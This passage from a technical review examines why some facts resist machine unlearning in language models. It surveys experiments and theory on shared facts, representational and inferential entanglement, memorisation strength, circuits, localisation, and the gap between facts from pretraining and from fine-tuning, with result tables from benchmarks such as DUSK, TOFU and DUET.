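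They stopped each method after the first epoch in which its score on professors unique to the remaining documents fell below 70. The table gives ROUGE-L scores, on a scale of 0 to 100, for six of the nine methods they tested.

| Model | Facts only in the removed document | Facts in all five documents | Facts only in one remaining document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 83.8 | 98.6 | 88.7 |
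| Trained without the document | 5.2 | 98.3 | 84.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 24.3 | 50.7 | 52.5 |
| Gradient ascent with a retain term | 38.2 | 63.7 | 63.6 |
| NPO | 43.0 | 73.4 | 69.6 |
| NPO with a retain term | 27.1 | 54.4 | 51.1 |
| RMU | 55.1 | 74.0 | 64.0 |
| Task vectors | 35.3 | 62.4 | 69.1 |

None of the nine methods came close to the model trained without the document. The lowest score on the facts to be removed was 24.3, and by then the score on shared facts had roughly halved. Compared with the model trained without the document, eight of the methods lost a larger proportion of the shared facts than of the facts unique to the remaining documents, and RMU lost about the same proportion of each. For most methods, average scores on six general tests showed little of this damage.

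Unlearning damaged the shared facts more than the facts unique to the other documents, even though the model had seen the shared facts in five documents and five styles and scored highest on them beforehand. The removed document also states the shared facts, so the methods targeted them directly. Their redundancy may still have given them some protection. Under gradient ascent without a retain term, the model lost 71% of its score on facts unique to the removed document, 49% on shared facts and 41% on facts unique to the others. Unlearning targeted the first two groups in the same document, but the loss was smaller for the shared facts, which the model had seen more often and in more phrasings.

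The methods also stopped at different levels of damage, because the researchers checked the stopping rule only once per epoch. By the time they checked, the score meant to stay near 70 had fallen as low as 50.7. Small differences between methods are therefore not very informative, though all the methods failed in the same way.

### Why ascent removes too much

*Ascent Fails to Forget* (Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues, 2025) argues that gradient difference and similar ascent methods fail when the forget and retain sets are statistically dependent, meaning that examples in one carry information about the other. This dependence is the mathematical counterpart of DUSK's shared facts.

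In the simplest case, every example gives the model the same information. Suppose the model has one weight $w$, and the loss on each example is $e^{-w}$, so that a larger weight fits the data better. Training also adds a penalty on large weights, $\frac{\lambda}{2}w^2$. The loss is lowest where

$$e^{-w} = \lambda w.$$

With $\lambda = 0.1$, the solution is about 1.75. Now suppose that a developer wants to remove some of the examples. Retraining on the rest gives the same average loss and therefore the same weight, 1.75. Unlearning should do nothing. But subtracting the average loss on the forget set from the average loss on the retain set gives

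$$e^{-w} - e^{-w} + \frac{\lambda}{2}w^2 = \frac{\lambda}{2}w^2,$$

which is lowest at $w = 0$. The method erases everything the model learned, including what the retained examples still support.

Mavrothalassitis and colleagues prove a more general version for a type of classifier called logistic regression. For a range of forget-set sizes, retraining and ascent move a weight in opposite directions from its original value. Stopping ascent early doesn't help, because even its first step moves away from the retrained model. The researchers find similar ranges when the forget and retained sets overlap only partly, with forget examples that point mostly, but not entirely, in a different direction from retained ones.

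Further training on the retain set doesn't always repair the damage. One of the paper's examples has 14 data points in four clusters, and a classifier that gets 13 of them right. The developer wants to remove two of the four points in one cluster. Retraining without them gives the same classifier, which gets 11 of the remaining 12 right. With gradient ascent, the two forgotten points cancel out the two retained points beside them, as if the whole cluster had been removed. This leads to a different classifier that gets only 10 of the 12 right. Ordinary training can get stuck at this second classifier because it is a local minimum, where every small change makes the loss worse.

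They also show what correct forgetting should look like when the forget set $F$ is a random sample of the training data. If a model has never seen $F$, its accuracy there should be close to its accuracy on any other unseen data. The probability that the two differ by at least $\epsilon$ is at most

$$2e^{-2|F|\epsilon^2}.$$

For a forget set of 1,000 examples and a gap of five percentage points, this is about 1.3%. So if a retrained model would get 90% of unseen examples right, an unlearned model that gets almost none of the forget set right has overshot badly.

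This matters less for arbitrary facts than for facts a model could guess or derive from what it still knows. A model that has never encountered an invented professor can't work out the professor's office number, so its accuracy should be near zero. The experiments in *Ascent Fails to Forget* use image classifiers, and its theory covers only ascent methods, so neither explains the failures of RMU in DUSK.

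### Shared representations

Representational entanglement exists only inside the model, so researchers can't find it by reading the training data, as they can with textual overlap. Earlier studies tested its effects by changing the data or the unlearning algorithm, so their results could have had other explanations. In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) kept both fixed and changed how the model was built up during training.

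They trained six models with 254 million parameters each on English Wikipedia. The forget set was all the biology articles, about 3.7% of the text. Articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment formed an adjacent set, and the rest formed the retain set.

To separate biology from other subjects, they used selective gradient masking, which other researchers had developed to remove dangerous capabilities. In each layer, they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 feed-forward units for biology. While the masking was on, biology articles changed only the reserved weights. For a tenth of the other articles, the researchers switched the reserved part off so that the model learned to work without it. The remaining articles updated all the weights as usual. The researchers applied masking to the six models for the last 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of training.

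To check whether this had worked, the researchers averaged the final hidden states for each test article and measured how far the biology articles lay from the others. On all three measures they used, the biology articles moved further away as masking increased, with the largest jump between 40% and 60%. The retain and adjacent sets also moved apart, but only a quarter to a third as much.

They applied three unlearning methods to every model without using any information about the masking. The first, weighted gradient ascent, is gradient difference that gives more weight to tokens the model predicts confidently. The second, weight divergence regularisation, trains on the retain set while pushing the weights as far as possible from their starting values. The third was RMU.

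They compared the models when the average loss on biology text had risen by 0.4, meaning the probability of the correct next token had fallen by about a third on a typical token. The table shows how much less collateral damage there was in the most separated models than in the model trained without masking.

| Method | Damage to retained subjects | Damage to adjacent subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted gradient ascent | About 4 times lower | About 4 times lower |
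| Weight divergence regularisation | About 1.3 times lower | Slightly lower, within the margin of error |
| RMU | About 4 times lower | No clear difference |

The results are strongest for weighted gradient ascent, where the six models split into the same two groups as in the hidden-state measurements, and those masked for at least 60% of training did much better. For weight divergence regularisation, the margins of error overlap on the retain set as well. Separating biology may have helped this method less because its loss doesn't use the forget set. RMU did so little damage that a fourfold difference is small in absolute terms, and the model with 20% masking did about as well as the most separated ones.

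Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that they could not change entanglement alone. They changed the training procedure, which altered entanglement but may also have altered other properties of the models. One obvious candidate is where the knowledge is stored. Masking also concentrates biology knowledge in a small set of weights, which might make it easier to remove regardless of how the hidden states are arranged. The models differed in how well they predicted text before unlearning, too, but the researchers allowed for this by measuring changes from each model's starting point.

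The experiment also has only one trained model at each level of masking. The researchers repeated each unlearning run with five random seeds, but this doesn't show how much the results would vary between separately trained models. The experiment is still the most direct evidence that representational entanglement increases collateral damage. It also fits the finding from fine-tuning that new facts interfere most with old ones whose subjects have similar names. In both cases, changing one piece of knowledge does more damage to another when the model represents the two similarly.

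### Facts that follow from other facts

Even if a method removed a single fact completely and affected nothing else, the fact could still be easy to deduce. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Wu, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from an invented family, in which a developer wants a model to forget that Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross. If the model retains the facts that Xavier Ross is Camila's husband and that he is Wyatt's father, anyone who obtains those two facts can deduce the third.

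Removing one of the two supporting facts may not be enough either, because the same fact may remain in the model in another form. Suppose the model contains five facts: that Camila's child is Wyatt, that Wyatt's father is Xavier, that Xavier's child is Wyatt, that Camila's husband is Xavier, and that Xavier's wife is Camila. Suppose also that a husband's child counts as his wife's child, as in the benchmark.

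| Facts removed | Facts remaining | Does it still follow that Camila's child is Wyatt? |
|---|---|---|
| Camila's child is Wyatt | The other four | Yes |
| Camila's child is Wyatt; Wyatt's father is Xavier | Xavier's child is Wyatt; both facts about the marriage | Yes |
| Camila's child is Wyatt; both facts about Xavier and Wyatt | Both facts about the marriage | No |
| Camila's child is Wyatt; both facts about the marriage | Both facts about Xavier and Wyatt | No |

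Wu and colleagues call a fact deeply unlearned if it can't be deduced from the facts that remain. The last two rows show minimal ways to achieve this, since restoring any of the removed facts would make the target deducible again. A developer therefore has to make the model forget either the marriage or the father, but can choose which.

They measure success with two scores. Recall is the share of a minimal set that the method removed, using whichever minimal set gives the highest share:

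$$\text{Recall} = \max_{U^*} \frac{|U \cap U^*|}{|U^*|}.$$

Here $U$ is the set of facts the method removed and $U^*$ is a minimal set. Accuracy is the share of facts outside that minimal set that the model still knows. If a method removed the target and also the facts that Wyatt's father is Xavier and that Xavier's wife is Camila, its recall would be 2/3, because it removed two of the three facts in either minimal set. Its accuracy would be 1/2, and the target would still follow from the remaining facts.

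The benchmark, which later work calls Eval-DU, originally had 400 family relationships and 300 biographical facts about 100 invented people, with 48 rules for deducing relationships. Some targets required removing more than ten facts. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned four models on the benchmark and tried to remove 55 facts, one at a time, with gradient ascent, NPO, task vectors and a version of the Harry Potter method.

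Gradient ascent could remove the target fact alone with little other damage. But no method averaged at least 0.8 on both recall (the share of a minimal set that was removed) and accuracy (the share of other facts about these people that was kept). Among results with a recall of at least 0.8, the highest accuracy was 0.77, for gradient ascent on Llama2-7B. The model therefore lost almost a quarter of the other facts, mostly other family relationships rather than birthplaces and jobs. Even then, the target could still be deducible, because part of the minimal set could remain.

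The test was harsh in that it gave the methods only the target fact, so they could remove the supporting facts only through side effects. The results show that this is an inefficient way to break a chain of inference, but not that a method would fail if it were also given the supporting facts to remove.

Unlearning is usually judged by comparison with a model that never saw the fact. But a model that had never read about Camila and Wyatt would still allow the same deduction if it had read about the marriage and about Wyatt's father. Unlearning could therefore be complete by this standard while the fact remained easy to work out. Inferential entanglement makes a fact hard to keep from a user because the fact can be deduced from related knowledge, but it is not evidence that the weights still hold the fact itself.

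Real facts have many more such connections, and most are less certain than family rules. In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025) give the example of unlearning that removes the fact that Mount Fuji is a volcano but leaves the facts that it has a crater at the summit and that volcanic activity forms craters. They asked unlearned models about facts connected to each target and kept the answers given with enough confidence. A stronger language model, checked against human evaluators, then judged whether the target followed from those answers. Standard tests overestimated how well unlearning had worked, and even related facts in which a model had low confidence could substantially undermine the removal.

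One remedy is to find the supporting facts and remove as few of them as possible. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, using relationships between Harry Potter characters in two recent models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma4-31B. Removing the fact that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings may leave the fact that Arthur and Molly are the parents of both, from which the sibling relationship can be inferred. Their method searches the model for such paths between the two names. It then picks facts to remove so that every path is broken and the model's total confidence in the removed facts is as low as possible.

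Suppose the model is 95% confident that Arthur is Ron's father and 90% confident that he is Ginny's, and 90% confident that Molly is Ron's mother and 60% confident that she is Ginny's. The method would remove Ginny's link to each parent, losing a total confidence of 0.9 + 0.6 = 1.5, and keep both of Ron's links. Wang, Niu and colleagues report that the method made the targets much harder to infer than removing only the targets did, and that it did less damage than removing every supporting fact.

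The method can break only the paths it finds. The researchers searched the models' hidden states as well as their answers, because searching the answers alone missed many connections. They don't claim that this finds every one. Even a perfect search would enlarge the developer's forget set. In the example, to make the model forget that Ron and Ginny are siblings, the developer must also make it forget who Ginny's parents are.

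## How strongly a fact is memorised

Memorisation strength, the last of the four proposed causes of stickiness, is how confident and consistent a model is about a fact before unlearning. The categories from HighlyKnown to Unknown are a rough scale of it. Wang, Niu and colleagues chose to remove the facts about the Weasleys that the model was least confident about.

A model often memorises a fact more strongly when the fact appears more frequently in training, but it can also memorise a rare fact strongly or a common one weakly. TOFU's fictitious authors appear only in a small fine-tuning set, yet a model can learn to recite the answers about them almost perfectly. Allen-Zhu and Li's model was trained about 540 times on a single biography of each person and still answered fewer than a tenth of the questions correctly.

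### A score based on leaving an example out

Much of the research on memorisation and unlearning uses a narrower definition, which comes from work on image classifiers. The memorisation score of a training example $i$, with input $x_i$ and label $y_i$, is

$$\text{mem}(i) = \Pr[f_{D}(x_i) = y_i] - \Pr[f_{D \setminus i}(x_i) = y_i].$$

Here $f_D$ is a model trained on the whole dataset and $f_{D \setminus i}$ is one trained on everything except example $i$. Suppose a classifier labels an ordinary cat photo correctly 99% of the time if the photo was in its training data and 98% of the time if it wasn't. The photo's score is the difference, 0.01. If a cat photo is mislabelled as a truck, the classifier might predict "truck" 97% of the time when trained on that photo and 2% of the time otherwise, for a score of 0.95.

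A model can be very confident about an example with a low memorisation score. A single web page that gives the capital of France has a score near zero because the model would know the answer without it, but all such pages together would have a high score. *Unlearning in- vs. out-of-distribution data in LLMs under gradient-based method* (2024) therefore leaves out the whole forget set when it measures memorisation in language models.

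In *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*, Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024) tested whether the score predicts how hard an example is to unlearn. They computed it for every training image in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of small labelled pictures. They built three forget sets of 3,000 images each, one with the lowest scores, one with scores nearest 0.5 and one with the highest.

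Each method's score measured how closely the unlearned model's accuracy matched that of a model retrained without the forget set. The score is the product of three terms, each equal to 1 minus the accuracy gap between the two models on the forget set, the retain set or unseen test images, so a perfect match scores 1. With gaps of 30, 2 and 2 percentage points, the score is 0.7 × 0.98 × 0.98, or about 0.67.

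For most methods, the combined score fell as memorisation rose. The least memorised images needed no unlearning, since the original model already behaved much like the retrained one on them. Two methods that train the model on wrong labels showed the reverse pattern. They lowered accuracy on the forget set so much that it came close to the retrained model's accuracy on highly memorised images but fell below it on less memorised ones.

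Zhao and colleagues used these differences to treat a mixed forget set in stages. On CIFAR-10, they left the least memorised images alone, trained further on the retained images to weaken the middle group, and relabelled the most memorised group. This scored 0.965, compared with 0.849 for the best single method applied to the whole set at once. Splitting the set at random usually gave worse results, so the benefit came from grouping images by memorisation.

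Part of the main result follows from the definition. A high score means that the original and retrained models disagree about an example, so unlearning has to change the model's output more, but not that the output is harder to change. Several methods substantially lowered accuracy on the most memorised images, while accuracy on the least memorised ones often stayed high. When relabelling did lower it, later stages of unlearning raised it again. If stickiness means that a model keeps giving the right answer, the least memorised images were the sticky ones, and a famous fact stated on thousands of pages is more like them than like a mislabelled photo of a cat.

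The score also takes a lot of compute, because calculating it requires training many models with examples left out. Zhao and colleagues found that the model's confidence can substitute for the score and takes less compute. The relationship was negative, so low-confidence images tended to have high memorisation scores and were harder to unlearn. Their finding therefore doesn't directly support the idea that the facts a language model produces most confidently are the hardest to remove. *Re-understanding Graph Unlearning through Memorization* (2026) doesn't directly support it either. It found that the score also tracks unlearning difficulty in neural networks that classify the nodes of a graph.

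### When memorised examples are easier to forget

Chang and Khanna (2026) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Why Some Models Resist Unlearning*. They added random noise to CIFAR-10 images and trained a classifier until it labelled every training image correctly. Noisier images make the classifier rely more on quirks of individual images. They then ran gradient ascent on a tenth of the images (the forget set) while continuing ordinary training on the rest. After 400 steps, the average loss on the forget set was about 1.4 with the least noise, 2.4 with a medium amount and 5.5 with the most.

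Their explanation depends on how closely the training updates for different examples align. If the forget and retain sets share a strong pattern, training on the retain set largely cancels gradient ascent on the forget set, and the model barely changes. Noise differs from image to image, so training on the retain set cancels little of the ascent. Chang and Khanna prove a version of this for a small two-layer network.

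The two results can both be true because they measure different things. The model's performance on a quirky example has to drop further to match a retrained model's, and it may also drop faster. The noise experiment measured only how fast the forget loss rose, which varied widely between runs, and didn't compare examples at a fixed level of collateral damage. Neither study tested language models. If the explanation carries over to them, a model could memorise an isolated fact, such as an invented phone number, very strongly and still lose it easily, because no retained fact would support it.

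### Why gradient ascent starts slowly and ends badly

Answers that a language model is confident in should resist gradient ascent at first. Gradient ascent reverses the pretraining update, so it lowers the correct token's score, or logit, in proportion to $1 - p$, where $p$ is the token's current probability. This factor is 0.01 when $p$ is 0.99 and 0.70 when $p$ is 0.30, which is seventy times as large.

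The logit of the confident answer also has to fall further. If the other logits stay fixed, the answer's log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, fall one for one with its logit. Lowering the probability from 0.99 to 0.05 therefore takes a drop of about 7.5 in the logit, while lowering it from 0.30 to 0.05 takes about 2.1.

Suppose each step lowers the logit by a tenth of the push. The answer that starts at a probability of 0.30 reaches 0.05 in about 25 steps. The one that starts at 0.99 needs about 1,070. The first 1,030 of those only bring it down to 0.5, and the last 40 take it from there to 0.05. A developer watching the model's answers would see almost no change for a long time and then a sudden drop.

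The push from gradient ascent grows as the answer becomes less likely, and is near its maximum when the answer is almost gone. A step size large enough to shift confident answers in a reasonable time is therefore much too large once they have shifted. This helps explain why, as *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (2025) describes, gradient ascent often works for a few passes through the data and then ruins the model.

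Other losses change how the push depends on the answer's probability. Weighted gradient ascent, which *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (2025) introduces, multiplies the push by a power of that probability. *CE-U* (2025) trains the model towards its own predictions with the correct token ruled out, which makes the push equal to $p$. The table gives the push on the correct token's logit for an answer that starts at a probability of 0.99, with the adjustable constants for weighted ascent and NPO set to 1.

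| Loss | Push at 0.99 | Push at 0.50 | Push at 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Weighted gradient ascent | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| NPO | 0.01 | 0.34 | 0.09 |
| CE-U | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.05 |

Weighted ascent and NPO prevent the runaway ending but still start slowly. With CE-U at the same step size, the confident answer falls to 0.05 in about 265 steps and the other in about 190, so the confident one takes 1.4 times as long instead of more than 40 times. The loss function could therefore account for much of the apparent resistance of confident facts. However, *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* warns that too strong a weighting can weaken the push so much that unlearning stops early.

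This is only an illustration. Real updates change weights that many facts share, so removing a weakly held fact can also weaken a strongly held one. Common optimisers such as Adam also rescale updates according to recent gradient sizes, which shortens the slow start when the model is equally confident about every fact in the forget set.

The experimental results only partly fit the arithmetic. In UNLamb, gradient ascent on Gemma affected the popular facts, which the model knew better beforehand, less than the rare ones. On Llama, both groups started with ROUGE-L scores near 1, but the scores for popular facts fell much further. ROUGE-L can't distinguish a probability of 0.9 from one of 0.999, so the groups may still have differed in how strongly they were memorised. But if the popular facts were memorised more strongly, their scores should have fallen less.

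Comparisons between models also give the proposal little support. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) found that larger models memorised the target text more strongly before unlearning. Afterwards, models of all sizes scored in a similar range on the forget set, and the larger ones kept more of their other abilities. The experiment used SimNPO and a new method, so it doesn't rule out a stronger effect under plain gradient ascent.

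### Predicting difficulty from circuits

Two facts can have the same probability and still depend on different parts of a model. *A Mechanistic Perspective and Circuit-Guided Difficulty Metric for Unlearning* looks for the source of unlearning difficulty in circuits, the sets of connections between attention heads, feed-forward layers and the output that produce a prediction. The researchers estimate each connection's importance by approximating how much the prediction would change if they altered the signal passing through it.

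Their difficulty score takes three steps. First, they run gradient difference and search the forget set for a small group of examples whose loss ends up high (easy to unlearn) and another whose loss stays low (hard to unlearn). They repeat this five times and keep the examples that appear every time. Second, they extract a reference circuit for each group from the original model. Third, they extract the circuit of any fact they want to score and measure its similarity to the easy circuit, $s_E$, and the hard one, $s_H$. The score is

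$$\frac{1 - s_E}{(1 - s_E) + (1 - s_H)}.$$

A fact with similarities of 0.8 to the easy circuit and 0.6 to the hard one scores 0.2/(0.2 + 0.4), or 0.33, which puts it on the easy side.

The researchers tested the score by using it to choose new forget sets from TOFU, then unlearned them from Llama-3.2-1B with the same settings they used for the standard set. Efficacy here is 100 minus the remaining ROUGE score, so higher is better.

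| Method | Standard set | Hard set | Easy set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 43.4 | 33.2 | 50.4 |
| NPO | 54.0 | 35.7 | 57.9 |
| SimNPO | 65.5 | 47.9 | 67.3 |
| UNDIAL | 68.3 | 57.9 | 68.6 |
| Average | 57.8 | 43.7 | 61.1 |

On average, unlearning efficacy fell by 14.1 points for hard sets and rose by 3.3 for easy sets. With hard sets, the model also lost more of the knowledge it was meant to keep, scoring 2.4 points lower on the retain set. In a second test, on a film recommendation model, the drop for hard sets was about 20 points.

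The hard facts relied on longer pathways that ended later in the network. A connection from the tenth feed-forward layer straight to the output appeared in 36% of hard circuits and 20% of easy ones. One from the third layer to the seventh appeared in 47% of easy circuits and 23% of hard ones. Easy facts also reused a few connections more heavily, while hard facts were spread over many rarely used ones. The researchers suggest that unlearning can disable the easy facts by disrupting a few connections but has to change many to remove the hard ones. These are differences of degree, and no experiment altered the circuits to test whether this affected difficulty.

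The score depends on earlier unlearning runs, although the researchers present it as something a developer can compute before unlearning. They chose the reference examples by their outcomes in those runs, so a fact counts as hard if its circuit resembles those of facts that had already proved hard to unlearn in the same model. Still, references chosen with gradient difference also separated hard from easy facts under NPO, SimNPO and UNDIAL. Scores based on references chosen with UNDIAL had a correlation of 0.76 with the original scores.

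The wording of TOFU's answers may also inflate the gap. An answer that gets the genre wrong can still score high on ROUGE, as in the Carmen Montenegro example, and the word "genre" appears 45 times among the hard facts and 28 times among the easy ones.

Most of the evidence comes from invented authors who appeared only in the model's fine-tuning data. Every author has the same number of questions, so frequency can't easily explain the differences. But because the evidence is from fine-tuning, nobody knows whether late pathways also distinguish the hard-to-remove facts among those learned in pretraining. Another measure of difficulty, based on how much an example's probability changes when the weights are slightly disturbed, had a correlation of only −0.27 with the circuit score. At least one of these measures must therefore miss much of what makes a fact hard to remove.

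### Does it help to know where a fact is stored?

If a fact depends on particular parts of a model, changing only those parts should remove it with less collateral damage. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) argues for changing the feed-forward layers that look up a fact rather than the later parts that turn it into an answer. Changing only the later parts could leave the fact available by another route. Torkzadehmahani (2025), in *Improved Localized Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Memorization*, also reports better trade-offs from updating only the most important weights.

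In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) tested the idea more strictly. They studied value vectors, which a feed-forward layer adds together to form its output, and used three existing methods to find the 10% most relevant to the TOFU forget set. In both Llama and OLMo, unlearning confined to those vectors had a worse trade-off than unlearning confined to a random 10%.

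The methods might have picked the wrong vectors, so Lee and colleagues ran a second experiment where they knew the right ones. They fine-tuned a model on the retain set, then taught it the forget set while updating only a randomly chosen tenth of the value vectors. They then tried to remove the forget set by updating either the same vectors or a different random tenth. Across two models and four unlearning methods, they found no significant difference between the two choices. With NPO on Llama, for example, the area under the trade-off curve was 0.619 for the same vectors and 0.625 for the different ones.

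Lee and colleagues conclude that unlearning doesn't require changing any fixed set of weights. But they measured what the models could still produce, and a change elsewhere in the model can cancel a fact's effect on the output without changing the vectors that encode the fact. Their test therefore can't distinguish suppression from removal.

In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) built models that make the distinction easier to study. They continued pretraining 1-billion- and 7-billion-parameter OLMo models on ordinary text mixed with personal details of 1,200 invented people. Training on the ordinary text could change all the weights. The people were split into six groups, and training on each group's details could change only that group's own random 5% of the eligible weights. When each group was limited to 1% or 2%, the models failed to memorise the details reliably.

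They then removed email addresses, birth cities, phone numbers and driver's licence numbers, and checked which weights had changed. Their precision measure is the chance that a weight storing the forgotten details shows more sign of targeted change than a weight that doesn't store them, so guessing gives 0.5. SimNPO and two methods that try to locate knowledge before changing it scored between 0.50 and 0.52, even when they almost entirely stopped the model from giving the details.

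For comparison, Boglioni and colleagues ran gradient difference on only the weights that stored the forget set. This method scored about 0.91, removed nearly everything and left the retained details intact. On the 7-billion-parameter model, it changed MMLU scores by at most 1.5 points, while SimNPO lowered them by 25 to 31. When the researchers later trained the models on other people's details, fewer of the removed email addresses came back with this method than with any other. SimNPO did equally well on phone and licence numbers.

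These results seem to contradict those of Lee and colleagues, but the comparisons differ. *LACUNA* has no run that confines gradient difference to an equal number of wrong weights, so some of the benefit may come from changing fewer weights. Lee and colleagues included that control but did not try to recover the facts. An experiment with both the control and a recovery attempt would show whether changing the right weights matters for lasting removal.

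The *LACUNA* models also store the forget and retain sets in separate weights by design, which rules out much of the entanglement that makes unlearning harm retained knowledge. Researchers don't agree on where ordinary models store facts. In *AI Engram*, Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026) used the inputs to each layer to estimate where TOFU facts are stored. The traces were concentrated in attention weights and feed-forward gates, which are separate from the value vectors that Lee and colleagues studied. Subtracting the traces left less word-for-word recall than any of eight other methods. However, on tests of whether the facts had been in the training data, the model's results were further from those of a model that had never seen them.

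Some facts may be hard to remove even when their location in the model is known. In *LACUNA*, most of the few people whose details resurfaced after SimNPO also had their details resurface after the precisely targeted method. Differences in how strongly the model had memorised the details could explain this. Boglioni and colleagues used only people whose details the model could already recite, but they didn't report whether it had been more confident when reciting the details that later resurfaced.

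## Whether a fact came from pretraining or from fine-tuning

Much of the research on memorisation strength tests removal on facts that researchers had just taught the model by fine-tuning. In practice, developers usually need to remove facts that the model learned in pretraining. If recently added facts are easier to remove, many published successes overstate what unlearning can do.

### Why researchers test on invented authors

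TOFU, a benchmark about fictitious authors, is the best-known example. Recent papers such as *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) and *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections* (2026) still use it. A model learns TOFU's 4,000 question-answer pairs in five passes of fine-tuning, and the task is then to remove what it learned about 2, 10 or 20 of the 200 authors.

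Maini and colleagues describe the restriction to fine-tuned knowledge as a limitation "by design". It means researchers don't have to search a pretraining collection for what the model has already read about each author. They can also produce a reference model with little compute, by fine-tuning another copy of the original model on the authors it should still know about. For pretrained knowledge, they would have to repeat pretraining.

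The reference model allows a strict test. For each question about a forgotten author, Maini and colleagues calculate a truth ratio,

$$R_{\text{truth}} = \frac{\text{average probability of five wrong answers}}{\text{probability of a reworded correct answer}},$$

with each probability adjusted for the length of the answer. A low ratio means that the model still favours the truth. Unlearning succeeds if a statistical test can't tell the unlearned model's ratios from those of the reference model. None of the four methods they tried passed when the forget set contained two authors. With larger forget sets, the models that passed had become unusable. TOFU is therefore not an easy test, even though its facts are new to the model.

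Maini and colleagues had in mind a private person who appears in a single Wikipedia article, and they doubt that it even makes sense to forget a global pop star. But a model learns about the private person in pretraining too, and TOFU's invented authors may be unusually separate from the rest of the model's knowledge. When Maini and colleagues used gradient difference to remove ten of these authors from Llama-2-7B, scores fell sharply on the other invented authors, fell less on real authors, and hardly changed on general facts. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning, also notes that TOFU's facts have little entanglement with real data. *OpenUnlearning* (2025) separately warns that TOFU reuses its training questions in evaluation, which may inflate scores.

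### The same facts with and without extra fine-tuning

In *Anatomy of Unlearning*, Borisiuk, Savchenko and colleagues (2026) built DUET, a benchmark of about 28,600 Wikidata facts, and scored each fact's popularity by the number of Wikipedia links for its subject and answer. They compared the released Llama-3.1-8B with a version that had extra fine-tuning on all of DUET. The fine-tuning used LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones.

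They then tried to remove either the most popular 5% or the rarest 5% of the facts about cities, 482 facts in each case. A second language model judged whether the answers were correct. The table gives the results for popular facts.

| Model and method | Forget set: ROUGE-L | Forget set: judged accuracy | Retain set: ROUGE-L | Retain set: judged accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, before unlearning | 0.766 | 0.915 | 0.871 | 0.839 |
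| Gradient ascent | 0.918 | 0.804 | 0.864 | 0.752 |
| Gradient difference | 0.908 | 0.817 | 0.884 | 0.760 |
| NPO | 0.922 | 0.793 | 0.888 | 0.823 |
| Fine-tuned, before unlearning | 0.935 | 0.862 | 0.990 | 0.862 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.206 | 0.261 | 0.733 | 0.555 |
| Gradient difference | 0.220 | 0.254 | 0.760 | 0.588 |
| NPO | 0.364 | 0.276 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

Gradient ascent cut the fine-tuned model's ROUGE-L score from 0.935 to 0.206 but raised the pretrained model's from 0.766 to 0.918. Borisiuk and colleagues suggest that unlearning acted on the pretrained model like more fine-tuning on familiar facts. But the model can't have learned the facts any better, because its judged accuracy fell from 0.915 to 0.804. Before unlearning, most of its answers were right but often worded differently from the reference. Most of the rise in ROUGE-L therefore seems to come from the wording of its answers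 moving closer to the reference.

Gradient difference can teach a model the answer format directly because it also trains on correct answers from the retain set. It is less clear how gradient ascent could teach the format, since it only makes the reference answers less likely. Gradient ascent may have raised the score by making the answers longer. It lowers the probability of stopping where the reference answer stops, and extra words can raise a ROUGE-L recall score but never lower it. The rise didn't appear in Gemma 7B, where gradient ascent lowered the pretrained model's score on popular facts from 0.698 to 0.032 and destroyed much of its other knowledge.

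Judged accuracy still suggests some resistance in the pretrained model, where it fell by about 0.1, compared with 0.6 in the fine-tuned one. But the pretrained model also lost less of the knowledge it was meant to keep, so it may have changed less overall. Under gradient ascent, the pretrained model lost 1.3 points on the forget set for every point it lost on the retain set, while the fine-tuned model lost 2.0. Under NPO the order reversed, and the pretrained model lost about 7.6 points to the fine-tuned model's 3.3. The results for popular facts therefore don't show which model's knowledge was harder to remove.

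Rare facts allow a better comparison because judged accuracy on them fell by a similar amount, 0.20 to 0.27, in both models under all three methods. Accuracy on retained facts fell by 0.09 to 0.17 in the pretrained model, which lacked the extra fine-tuning, but by only 0.01 to 0.03 in the fine-tuned model.

These results still don't show that facts from pretraining are harder to remove than facts from fine-tuning. DUET contains only facts that Llama already answered roughly correctly, so both models had learned them in pretraining, and one was then trained on them again. That model was also trained again on the facts it was meant to retain, which probably protected them. Borisiuk and colleagues recommend this extra training before unlearning, and their results support that advice better than they support the claim that a fact's origin affects how hard it is to remove.

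The kind of fine-tuning also matters. When the researchers fine-tuned all the weights, the score on popular facts after NPO was 0.997, compared with 0.364 when they used LoRA and the same NPO settings. On a mixture of topics, the fully fine-tuned models collapsed, with scores of 0.144 or less. In Gemma, NPO lowered the score on popular facts only from 0.994 to 0.961 in the fine-tuned model, but from 0.698 to 0.429 in the pretrained model.

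### Real and invented faces

Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*, compared facts that actually came from different stages of training, using models that accept both images and text. Their benchmark, GEMMU, covers 139 real people, landmarks, car brands and fruits that the models knew from pretraining. For comparison, they fine-tuned the models with LoRA on facts about 40 invented people and 40 invented landmarks.

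They then ran NPO with identical settings on the real and invented faces and landmarks. In both LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B, performance on the invented ones collapsed within the first epoch, while performance on the real ones declined much more slowly. Averaged over eight methods, performance on the invented ones still declined faster, but the gap was smaller because some methods caused hardly any forgetting and others ruined the model.

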